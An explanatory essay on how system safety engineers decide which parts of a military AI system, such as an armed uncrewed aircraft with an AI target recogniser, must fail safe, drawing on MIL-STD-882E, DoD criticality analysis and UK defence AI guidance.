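# Deciding which parts of a military AI system must fail safe

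## What it means for part of a military AI system to fail safe

The parts of a military AI system include sensors, trained models, ordinary software, radios, switches, and the people who operate it. Most can fail without much consequence, but failures in a few can kill civilians or friendly troops, widen a conflict, or lose the mission. System safety engineers try to identify those few before the system enters service and decide what each should do when it fails. Their main American reference is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that covers hardware and software from design to disposal. It aims for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost", which implies that no one can protect everything. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing named after the standard's serial number, Pentagon safety officials DeLuca and Vega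 (2024) reported that a working group had counted 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and safe state

The usual example of a fail-safe device is a railway signal. The green light stays on only while an electric current holds a relay (a magnetic switch) in position. If a wire breaks or the battery runs flat, the relay drops, the signal turns red and the train stops. A part is fail-safe when its designers have built it so that its failure puts the system in a state that does not cause the harm in question. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition of the standard, gives nearly the same definition, in which the system reverts after a failure to "a state which will not cause a mishap" (an accidental loss). The 2012 edition does not define the term.

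Calling a part fail-safe means very little unless the fault and the harm are specified. The simple signal is fail-safe against a broken wire and a flat battery, but not against a stray wire that touches the relay's circuit. The stray wire can feed the relay current and turn the signal green with a train standing on the line ahead, unless the designers add protection such as better insulation or a second switch on the return side of the circuit.

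Some functions cannot safely stop. An aircraft that loses its only engine in flight has no safe state to switch to, so designers may fit several engines with independent controls. Propulsion is then fail-operational, meaning the function continues, perhaps in reduced form, after a part fails.

A safe state is the condition that designers want the system to enter after a failure, such as weapon locked, hold position or return to base. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines it in two conflicting ways. In the glossary, a system in a safe state can do no harm to humans or other entities. In the main text, a safe state is one that poses an acceptable level of risk for what the system is doing and where. For example, "armed" is not a safe state for a weapon in storage or transport, but it is one during an attack on a target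 ("except to the enemy"). The second definition is more useful for weapons because a state that harms nobody may not exist. An aircraft that loses power above a town can hurt somebody even if its weapons are locked, so designers have to look for the least dangerous state. The guide also advises crews to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state.

### Functions, hazards and losses

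A function is something the system does, such as identifying a target. A component is the hardware, software, model or person that does it. People count as components because the 2012 Department of Defense standard treats personnel and data, along with equipment, as parts of a system. Functions and components rarely match one to one. For example, preventing attacks without approval is a single function, but on a remotely operated aircraft it needs a radio, a person and a switch.

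A loss is an outcome that must not happen. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) let a system's stakeholders decide which outcomes count as losses, and they include mission failure along with death and damage. The official term "mishap" is narrower. For example, a patrol aircraft's failure to find the submarine it was looking for is a loss to its commander, but it is not a mishap if the aircraft returns undamaged.

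A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the escape of radioactive material is the hazard and the resulting deaths are the loss. The plant's engineers can control whether material escapes, but not the wind or the location of the nearby city, which also help determine whether anyone dies. Leveson and Thomas also require that a hazard be a condition the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. By the same reasoning, "missile armed with no approved target" is a hazard of an attack aircraft, but "missile armed" is not.

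Severity is the size of the harm, regardless of its probability, and risk combines the two. A missile that hits a ferry and kills the passengers is a more severe failure than one that drops unarmed into the sea and wastes money. The American standard sorts severity into four categories, from negligible to catastrophic.

Every judgement that part of a system fails safe holds only inside an operating envelope, the stated conditions of place, weather, targets, communications and enemy action in which the system is meant to work. Civilian engineers call the close equivalent an "operational domain". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system for motorways in daytime and good weather. A military example would be a sonar classifier tested only in deep, quiet water.

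Designers are looking for consequential components, meaning those whose failure, alone or with other likely failures, can lead to a loss that the designers have declared unacceptable. A component is safety-critical if that loss is severe harm and mission-critical if it is defeat of the mission. A guidance computer may be both, unlike a cabin reading lamp, which is neither.

### Why designers have to select

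Making every part of a military AI system fail safe would require extra hardware and extra work. A second radio, for example, adds weight and draws power, which leaves a small aircraft with less fuel or payload. Each safeguard also has to be designed, tested and maintained, and the aircraft can't fly during maintenance. Testing a part that could never hurt anyone takes hours away from testing the weapon release.

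Safeguards can also fail because of the malfunction they are meant to contain. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours; two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to carry battery smoke out through ducts. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke had no effective way out.

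A safeguard can cause an accident even when it works as designed. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software locks them until it detects a landing from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. In one of Leveson and Thomas's cases, the runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. The reversers stayed locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In another, in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trigger the weight switches. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. A safeguard also disrupted the car ferries of Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of the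 ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Automatic checks that can abort a mission will also stop some sound missions. Suppose an aircraft carries ten checks, and each one aborts one sound mission in twenty because of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, about 60 percent of sound missions will run to the end (0.95 to the tenth power). With forty such checks, about 13 percent will. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to other numbers of checks and false alarm rates, and making each check more sensitive tends to reduce the share of sound missions completed. The National Academies describe the same tradeoff for software that detects when a system has left its operating conditions, where engineers have to choose a setting that catches essentially all departures while keeping false alarms tolerable.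 An enemy who learns that uncertainty makes the aircraft abort can also create uncertainty on purpose.

American policy openly accepts some risk of unintended attacks in order to meet military objectives. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on weapons that select or engage targets with some independence, requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Developers therefore cannot satisfy the directive with a system that never engages a target. The directive does not require zero risk, but it does not follow that any particular level of risk is acceptable.

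There is a serious objection to selecting parts at all. Leveson and Thomas argue that safety in complex systems depends on how components interact, so an analyst who examines them one at a time and adds up the results will miss some of the ways people get hurt. The accidents above support this argument to a fair extent. It affects how designers should select parts, but they still have to select, because weight, money and time are limited whichever method they use. If they don't choose what to protect, those limits will determine what is protected. The objection does mean that designers need to start with losses and functions instead of a parts list, and consider components later.

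### Parts that break and parts that give a wrong answer

In everyday speech, a part fails when it breaks, as when a camera goes dark or a circuit burns out. Leveson and Thomas also collect accidents in which nothing broke. In one, a US Navy pilot ferrying missiles from one place to another carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

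The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, followed a similar pattern. The software had to shut off the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written them into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. But the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, and the false signals caused it to shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

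This kind of failure is routine in learned models. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, and the National Academies find that such components have significant error rates, partly because cameras cannot see everything and partly because the method is statistical. One image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, even though the computer it ran on had nothing to repair.

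Whether a designer can make a part fail safe depends largely on whether its failure can be detected. When a camera dies, it stops sending a picture, and a simple circuit can detect that and lock the weapon. Such a circuit can't detect the error when a model labels a bus as a missile launcher, because the model's message still arrives on time and in the right format. Adding a second copy of the model does not help, because it gives the same answer to the same picture. The system needs a different kind of safeguard, perhaps a different sensor, a limit on where the weapon can fire, or a person with a good view and enough time.

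The 2023 Department of Defense directive's definition of failure covers malfunctions and coding errors as well as jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (sending a false one), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, a recogniser that mistakes a plywood tank for a real one has failed, even if all its circuits work. The broad definition suits weapons because an opponent will work hard to cause such mistakes.

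### An armed aircraft in two settings

An invented example, an armed uncrewed aircraft, makes the choices easier to follow. Its camera takes pictures, and an AI target recogniser picks out objects that look like the target. A radio link carries the pictures to an operator, who approves or refuses each attack. Before launch, the operator's unit draws a boundary around the area where attacks are permitted. A geographic limit check uses satellite navigation to compare the aircraft's position with that boundary. The weapon release switch connects power to the missile only when it has both the operator's approval and a clear result from the check. Because a person selects every target, the aircraft would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

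In the first setting, the aircraft has a working link and searches for an enemy warship on the open sea. In the second, it searches for a military vehicle near a town while the enemy jams both the link and satellite navigation.

| Part | Function | Warship on open sea | Vehicle near a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Takes pictures of the area below | Few objects, plain background | Many vehicles, buildings and people |
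| AI target recogniser | Picks out likely targets | Large ships with distinctive shapes | Target may look like a civilian lorry |
| Radio link | Carries pictures out and decisions back | Steady | Drops out without warning |
| Operator | Approves or refuses each attack | Has a live picture and some time | Has late, broken or missing pictures |
| Geographic limit check | Blocks release outside the permitted area | Position reliable, boundary far from homes | Position missing or wrong, boundary close to homes |
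| Weapon release switch | Connects power to the missile | Same device | Same device |

The aircraft and its software are identical in both columns. A merchant ship or a neutral country's frigate may be in view, and an attack on either could have consequences well beyond the people on board.

### The procedure

Designers begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, which for this aircraft might be the death of civilians or friendly troops, an attack on a neutral ship, and the escape of the target. They identify the functions that bear on those losses and grade each one by the severity of the harm and by how directly software controls it. Next they trace how component failures could combine to produce a loss, and separately look for commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked, such as a weapon release based on a ten-minute-old approval. For each consequential component, they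 choose a safe state or decide that its function has to continue, and then they build and test the protection. Some risk always remains, and under the 2012 Department of Defense standard an official with the proper authority has to accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazards. The standard divides the work into eight elements, which include writing a plan at the start and managing risk for the rest of the system's life, and it allows designers to return to an earlier step when a later finding contradicts an earlier one.

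## How the mission and the place of use determine what counts as critical

The first step of the procedure starts with what a commander wants done, then moves to losses, functions, and finally a list of parts. So whether a slow radio matters, for example, depends on what the aircraft is for and where it flies.

### From objectives to losses

Besides the operating envelope, designers can use two descriptions of the mission. A concept of operations describes how the force intends to use the system, including who launches it and who approves attacks. A mission thread lists the mission's tasks in order, from start to finish.

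The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a method for describing missions, which it uses mainly to decide what to develop and buy. Planners who follow DoD's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) record the mission's purpose, when and where it takes place, who is present and how the force will carry it out. They sort the people present into US forces, allies, adversaries, and neutral parties or noncombatants.

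Designers can turn these answers into a list of losses. The mission loss is a failure to achieve the purpose, so if the aircraft has to stop a warship from reaching a strait, the loss is that the warship gets through. Most of the remaining losses are harms to anyone in the three groups other than the adversary. Others depend on the location, because a stray missile in a neutral country's waters does political damage that it would not do in mid-ocean.

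The mission loss needs to be defined with a number. One of the guide's example measures of success is defeating 70 percent of an enemy fleet in less than five days. An aircraft that misses one ship has probably not failed under that order, but the same miss defeats the whole mission if the order is to stop that particular ship. Designers who don't know which order applies can't judge how much a missed detection matters.

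Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that a September 2023 change to the 2012 safety standard added a definition of civilian harm. The definition covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations. Unlike the standard's definition of a mishap, it is not limited to unintentional harm.

The Department of Defense severity scale is less useful for judging escalation. Suppose a missile glances off a neutral frigate, does $500,000 of damage and keeps one sailor off work for a week. The scale classes this as a "marginal" mishap, the third most severe of four categories, even if the neutral country then enters the war. Designers who want to prevent escalation have to list it as a separate loss.

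The armed aircraft therefore has a different list for each setting. Both lists include the target's escape and a wider conflict. The list for use at sea also includes an attack on a merchant or neutral ship, while the list for use near the town includes the death of residents.

### From losses to functions and components

A common mission thread for long-range attack has six tasks: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The thread doesn't specify who or what performs them, so planners add that in a second description, which DoD calls a mission engineering thread. For the armed aircraft, the camera and the AI recogniser find and track the target, and satellite navigation helps to fix its position. The operator, connected by the radio link, decides whether to attack. The release switch is used to engage, and the operator then assesses the damage through the camera and link.

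That account leaves out the geographic limit check, because a missile can destroy a vehicle with or without a boundary. The check is needed to prevent other losses, such as the deaths of residents, by blocking a release outside the permitted area. A designer who worked only from the mission thread would find the functions that make the attack succeed but miss most of those that prevent a wrong one. Designers therefore have to identify the function that prevents each loss involving harm and add it to the list.

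### The four levels of criticality analysis

DoD has a formal procedure, called criticality analysis, for deciding which functions are critical to a system's mission. DoD's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) defines a mission-critical function as one whose compromise would make the system less effective in the core mission "for which it was designed".

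The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment* divides the analysis into five steps. Engineers first group the mission's capabilities by importance, so training or reporting may rank below attack. They then identify the functions whose loss or corruption would probably cause the mission to fail, and give each a level from I to IV. Next, they trace each function to the components that perform it. They then grade the components, taking into account how many mission threads use each one and whether it has a backup. Finally, they identify who supplies the critical components.

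| Level | Effect of the failure on the mission | DAU's example from a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Total failure | A chip in the targeting computer; without it the aircraft cannot target anything on the ground |
| II | Significant or unacceptable degradation | The radar's processor; without it the pilot has to search by eye |
| III | Partial or acceptable degradation | A chip that guides GPS weapons; without it the other weapons still work |
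| IV | Little or no effect | None given |

DAU recommends buying the targeting chip from a trusted factory and fitting a second radar processor from a different supplier. It recommends nothing for the GPS chip because that chip is graded at a lower level. But the GPS chip's level depends on what the aircraft is carrying. On a flight with only GPS-guided bombs, losing the chip would leave no usable weapon for the attack, so the chip would belong in Level I.

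In a guidebook on protecting military technology, DoD (2022) advises engineers to trace what each critical function depends on, such as the start-up routine, and to treat that as critical too. Components with unobstructed access to a critical component can also be critical. If the armed aircraft had a weather receiver on the same data network as the release switch, the receiver could be critical even on a mission that didn't need a forecast.

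The supplier step reflects the procedure's purpose of stopping an enemy from planting malicious hardware or software. Preventing accidents is a separate effort. This focus on sabotage matters little for the ranking, since a targeting computer that stops because of a cracked joint ends the mission as surely as one that a saboteur has disabled. It matters more for what the list covers, because the 2024 instruction limits critical components to those that are, or contain, information and communications technology. That would exclude an exhausted operator or a cracked wing, though either can also end a mission. NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, a method from the US civilian standards agency, ranks systems and components by both their importance to the mission and the risk their failure may present.

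### Why safety needs a separate list

The Department of Defense safety standard instead treats a function as safety-critical if its failure or incorrect operation will directly cause a mishap in the top two severity categories. These cover death, permanent disability, the hospitalisation of three or more people, significant environmental damage, and losses of $1 million or more. The test for hardware and software items is looser, and includes any that could contribute to such a mishap or are meant to prevent one. Because the categories include financial loss, the engine of an expensive uncrewed aircraft can be safety-critical even when nobody is below it.

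A part can be mission-critical without being safety-critical, or the reverse. If the armed aircraft's camera fails over the open sea, the search ends, but the aircraft can still fly home by satellite navigation without hurting anyone, so the failure is only mission-critical. Suppose the aircraft also carries a transponder, a radio that reports its position to other aircraft. If the transponder fails in airspace shared with airliners, a collision could kill hundreds of people, but the attack could still go ahead. The transponder is therefore safety-critical but not mission-critical there. In a combat zone with no civilian traffic or other friendly aircraft, it may be neither.

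These examples are somewhat simplified, because many parts can fail in more than one way. A limit check stuck on "inside" lets the aircraft attack outside the boundary, which is a safety problem, while one stuck on "outside" blocks every attack, so the mission fails. A useful entry therefore names the function and how it fails, not just the part. Designers who make the check more likely to stick on "outside" move risk from the safety list to the mission list, and the commander ought to know about this trade-off.

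Each list leaves out components that the other includes, and both may leave out escalation. A component is consequential if it is on either list or if its failure could cause a loss that the official definitions don't cover.

### The armed aircraft in both settings

The table shows the results of both tests for the example, assuming that the order is to stop one particular target and that no second aircraft is available.

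| Part | Warship on open sea | Vehicle near a town, with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mission. The search ends without it. Ships move slowly, so a picture a few seconds old is seldom badly wrong. | Mission and safety. A frozen or blurred picture can hide people beside the target. |
| AI target recogniser | Mission, and safety if the operator also errs. It may miss the warship. If it mislabels a merchant ship, the operator has time to notice. | Mission and safety. It may label a civilian lorry as the target, and the operator may have no clear picture to check. |
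| Radio link | Mission. Without the link there is no approval and no attack. | Mission and safety. A late picture can lead the operator to approve an attack on a street that has since filled with people. |
| Operator | Mission and safety. The operator is the last person who can recognise a neutral ship. | Mission and safety. The operator has the same duty and worse information. |
| Geographic limit check | Mission. It can block a sound attack. A position error of a few hundred metres endangers nobody. | Mission and safety. The same error can permit a release over homes. |
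| Weapon release switch | Mission and safety. If it closes by itself, a missile may launch without approval. | Mission and safety. The fault is the same, with more people below. |

All six parts matter to the mission in both settings, but the camera, the link and the limit check are safety-critical only near the town. The recogniser's errors are also more dangerous there. At sea, hitting the wrong ship takes two errors, one by the recogniser and one by a person with a good view. Near the town, the person is so likely to make the second error that the recogniser's mistake may be enough.

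If the force wants one aircraft for both settings, the designers have to protect each part to the stricter of the two standards. Alternatively, they can exclude towns from the operating envelope, and the aircraft will be cheaper but less useful.

### Changing one factor at a time

The two settings differ in several ways, so the table cannot show which difference changed a part's grade. To find out, designers can start with the aircraft at sea and change only one condition.

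If a ferry route crosses the search area, but the link, the weather and the time available stay the same, more ships will resemble the target from some angle, and a mistake could kill several hundred passengers. The radio link is no more dangerous than before, but the recogniser and the operator need more protection. So does the missile's guidance, because a missile that misses the warship might now hit someone else.

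If there is no ferry but the link is lost, the mission fails completely, but safety is little affected because the aircraft is designed not to attack without the link. However, a force that keeps losing its link will be tempted to let the aircraft attack without an operator's approval, and the recogniser alone would then determine the target. Poor communications make the recogniser safety-critical mainly by leading people to make that change.

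The time available also affects which parts are critical. If the warship is about to fire on a friendly convoy and the operator has ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the operator can't compare the ship's outline with a reference book or call a colleague, and may just agree with the recogniser. This is true even if every part of the aircraft still works and the picture is just as clear. A two-second delay on the link, which hardly mattered before, now takes up a fifth of the time.

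Enemy interference differs from ordinary breakdown because the enemy chooses when it happens and can cause several failures at once. A false satellite signal can mislead both the navigation system and the limit check, since they use the same receiver. DoD's guidebook warns that malicious actors invalidate many of the usual assumptions about random and independent failures. Two safeguards that share an input should count as one if an enemy can interfere with that input.

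The last factor is whether an attack can be stopped after launch. Hales quotes a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as making a weapon safe, aborting it after launch and adjusting the size of its explosion. If the operator has 30 seconds after launch to steer the missile into empty water, they can still correct a mistaken approval. The abort command and the radio that carries it then become consequential functions. The same feature is less useful near the town, where there may be no empty ground within reach.

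Changing one factor at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Jamming satellite navigation over empty ocean makes the limit check unreliable, but nobody is nearby to be hurt. Near a town, the check protects residents as long as navigation works, but jamming there can make the check fail and kill people. After testing single changes, designers should test the combinations that an enemy or a plausible order would produce.

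### Sea and space

*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) compares autonomous underwater vehicles with satellites to show that transparency, one principle of responsible AI, requires different things depending on where a system is used.

Currents, salt and noise from animals and vessels disturb the data collected underwater, so a classifier can offer only probabilities. An underwater vehicle often has to identify a threat or avoid a mine in real time with little help from an operator, and a misclassified mine can cost lives or escalate a conflict. Meerveld and Lindelauf conclude that the vehicle should report how confident it is and have fail-safe mechanisms. Satellites follow largely predictable orbits, though debris and sensor limits leave some uncertainty. Decisions about avoiding a collision typically take hours or days, so people can review the calculation before and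 after the decision. An error can destroy a satellite and create debris that endangers others for years. For satellites, Meerveld and Lindelauf emphasize traceable calculations and model validation.

The comparison is about transparency and is not a hazard analysis, but it suggests where to look for critical components. For the underwater vehicle, these are probably the classifier and whatever stops the vehicle when the classifier is unsure. For the satellite, they are the orbit model and the people who check it. But the two cases differ in task as well as place. A satellite dodging an interceptor would have far less time than one avoiding old debris, and its operators would lose most of the advantage that Meerveld and Lindelauf attribute to space.

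They also offer a framework that sorts military uses into 75 contexts, by five domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict. They accept that a real mission can fall into more than one. The framework is useful as a prompt for designers, but it is too coarse for deciding which components are critical. In a high-intensity war, both settings of the armed aircraft would fall into the same context, an offensive attack from the air, even though half the parts in the table are graded differently in the two settings. The three dimensions leave out the number of people nearby, the state of the link and the time available.

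### When a system goes somewhere new

The main difficulty is that forces reuse equipment. Suppose engineers analysed the aircraft only for the open sea, where the boundary was 40 kilometres from the nearest house. They therefore gave the limit check a single satellite receiver and accepted position errors of up to 300 metres. Two years later a commander sends the aircraft to a town where the boundary is 200 metres from the nearest house. The safety paperwork does not cover this use, but a busy staff may not notice, since the aircraft is unchanged and the paperwork is complete and correct for the original use.

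Official definitions allow for this problem to varying degrees. The DoD instruction ties criticality to the mission for which the system was designed, so an analyst could follow it and never consider a second mission. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), makes dependability relative to a context that includes the task, the people involved and the environment. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, its staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the maker designed for, and test whether performance drops. The rule is less strict for older AI that the ministry repurposes, which should meet the directive as far as possible. Where it does not, staff must assess and manage the added risk.

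American guidance on buying software has a related gap. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and a conventional one through the planning phase of DoD's main process for acquiring software. They found weak or absent direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance, which can happen when missions or environments change. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps. The study assessed only the guidance, and some real programme offices may do better than it requires.

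### What should trigger a fresh analysis

DoD's guidebook calls for a new criticality analysis before each major technical review and whenever a critical component changes, with periodic updates once the system is in service. Moving an unmodified aircraft from the sea to a town would not by itself trigger a new analysis, so the next periodic update might come too late. A federal security control reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a cybersecurity research group, has a similar weakness. It states that the operational environment can affect how critical a component is, but requires the analysis only when a design is being developed, modified or upgraded.

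The same DoD guidebook has a better list of triggers for a different purpose, which is keeping technology out of foreign hands. Programmes that hold especially valuable technology must reconsider its protection when the system moves to a location its designers did not intend, when someone modifies it, or when the enemy's interest and skill change. Safety engineers could borrow most of the list. The 2012 safety standard already requires programme offices to consider changes in missions, users, interfaces, hardware and software after a system enters service. It also advises them to grade old software again when it becomes part of a larger group of connected systems.

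The operating envelope can make these triggers practical if its conditions are measurable. For example, it might require a boundary at least five kilometres from housing, a link delay under two seconds and a position error under 50 metres. A condition such as "suitable for maritime use" gives a staff officer little to check. Any planned mission outside one of the measurable limits would trigger a reassessment. A new type of target, a new weapon, an updated model or a new enemy method of jamming would also trigger one, even if the mission stayed within every limit. Legal rules can add other triggers.

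A wartime commander can reasonably object that an analysis that takes three months would always be out of date, because the enemy may change its methods every few weeks. Troops also have to fight without the aircraft while they wait for it, and some may die as a result.

A fresh analysis can build on the original. If the original table gives a reason for each entry, engineers can reconsider only the entries whose reasons no longer hold. For the move from sea to town, they would see at once that "a position error of a few hundred metres endangers nobody" is false. They can also analyse likely variations before a war, much as DoD's mission engineers compare alternatives with a baseline. A commander can narrow the new use while the work continues, for example by allowing attacks only with a live picture and a wider margin around homes.

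Some work can't be hurried in this way. If the recogniser learned from pictures of ships, nobody can know how well it recognises vehicles in a town until someone has collected suitable pictures and tested it. The British directive anticipates fast-changing conditions and allows use in them, but it requires the people who own the risk to understand the uncertainty and explain it to everyone involved in the operation. This is a sensible minimum, but a weak protection for residents, who take no part in the decision.

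The objection is strongest when a wrong answer would only make the mission fail. A force that tries the aircraft over an unfamiliar stretch of empty sea may waste a flight, but it will learn something. The objection is much weaker near a town, unless the vehicle is a launcher about to fire on people elsewhere. Waiting might then lead to more deaths than a hasty attack. That choice can't be read off a criticality table, but the commander should at least know which entries nobody has checked for use near the town.

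## Grading functions by severity and by how much the software controls

Once designers have listed the consequential functions, they have to decide how much analysis and testing each one needs. American programmes follow the 2012 Department of Defense safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and grade each software function by the worst accident it could cause and by how much the software controls. The two grades together set the minimum analysis and testing for that function.

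### Functional hazard analysis

Engineers start with a functional hazard analysis, in which they work out what would happen if each of the system's functions went wrong. Under the Department of Defense procedure, they break the system into its major components and describe what each one does and what it passes to the others. They then consider what would happen if each function stopped, worked badly, or acted at the wrong time or out of order. For each case, they record the immediate effect and the accident it could lead to, and rate how severe that accident would be. They also record whether hardware, software or a person performs the function, and trace each software function to the module of code that will perform it. Finally, they list requirements, such as a way to detect the fault or recover from it.

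If the armed aircraft's target recogniser stops, the operator receives no proposed targets, and the search fails without hurting anyone. If it works badly, it may label a civilian lorry as the target. The next effect is a wrong proposal on the operator's screen, and the final accident is the driver's death. If it works late, it may mark where the target stood a few seconds ago, after another vehicle has moved there.

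The standard advises engineers to do the functional hazard analysis early, while they can still decide which software modules to keep apart, and to update it when the design or use changes. However, the analysis is optional unless a contract specifically calls for it, while the grading tables are mandatory in any contract that invokes the standard, unless officials approve an alternative. A contract can therefore require a grade for every safety function without requiring the analysis that identifies those functions.

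### Severity and probability

An accident belongs in a severity category if it could have any one of the results in that row.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
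| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

The top severity category has no upper limit. A missile that kills one lorry driver and one that sinks a ferry with 300 passengers both count as catastrophic, so designers need another way to decide which accident to work on first.

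For hardware, engineers combine an accident's severity with its probability to get a level of risk. The figures in the second column come from an optional appendix to the standard.

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
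| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A possible death is never a low risk in this table, however improbable. Engineers can assign level F only when the hazard no longer exists, and training or warnings are never enough to justify it.

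The table works for a relay because a manufacturer can run thousands of identical relays until they stick and use the results to estimate how often the next one will. Software doesn't wear out, and identical copies respond to the same inputs in the same way, so running more copies adds little information. A defect stays hidden until an input triggers it. Most military software also serves a single application, so engineers seldom have a record from an earlier system. The standard calls the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers use the software's degree of control instead.

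### The control categories and the matrix

The five software control categories describe what the software does and what stands between its error and an accident.

| Software control category | What the software does | What can stop its error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware | Nothing can detect the error and safely step in |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | Independent safety mechanisms, or the operator, have time to step in, but a display error can let the accident happen |
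| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms cover each dangerous condition |
| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator | The operator does not have to act to avoid an accident |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | Nothing needs to |

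Engineers then look up the category and the severity in the standard's software safety criticality matrix, which gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5. Functions with an index of 1 require the most work.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
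| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index carries a level of rigor, the minimum analysis and testing that the programme owes the function.

| Index | Required work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
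| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | None |

Requirements analysis is meant to find dangerous cases that the written requirements leave out, such as the false touchdown signals on the Mars Polar Lander. Architecture analysis covers how developers divided the software and connected its parts, design analysis covers how each part will work, and code analysis covers the program itself.

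An index of 1 means that the programme should spend more effort on a function, not that the function is unacceptable or likely to fail. If that work is missing or incomplete, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can decide whether to accept the recorded risk.

### Grading the armed aircraft

A wrong label from the recogniser could kill somebody on a merchant ship or in a lorry near the town, so the severity is catastrophic in both settings. If the operator has to approve each attack, the recogniser only supplies information for a critical decision. The designers could then call it redundant fault tolerant (category 3), which gives an index of 2. Its developers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth.

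If the force removes the operator and lets a match from the recogniser count as approval, the geographic limit check still works, but it can't distinguish a lorry from a military vehicle inside the boundary. No independent check can catch that error before the missile launches, so the recogniser is autonomous (category 1) and its index is 1. This adds only code analysis to the required work, but that is the hardest part for a learned model.

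The force could also keep the operator but provide only a veto, for example by having the aircraft announce an attack and allow 20 seconds to stop it. The recogniser would then be semi-autonomous (category 2) at best, and the index for a catastrophic accident, such as one that kills someone, would still be 1. The Army's aviation safety office draws a similar line between AI decisions that a person can override and those that nobody can. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, expected the Army to field systems with decisions that people can override, but none beyond that level.

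An index of 2 for the recogniser with an approving operator is lenient. For information used in critical decisions, the redundant fault tolerant category requires several independent mechanisms, and the operator is only one. The operator sees pictures from the same camera as the recogniser, so a frozen camera can cause both to make mistakes. At sea, where the operator has time to compare sources, the designers could make a fair case for category 3 by adding a second source, such as radar or shipping reports. Near the town, with a jammed link, that case would be hard to make, and the index should be 1 with or without the operator.

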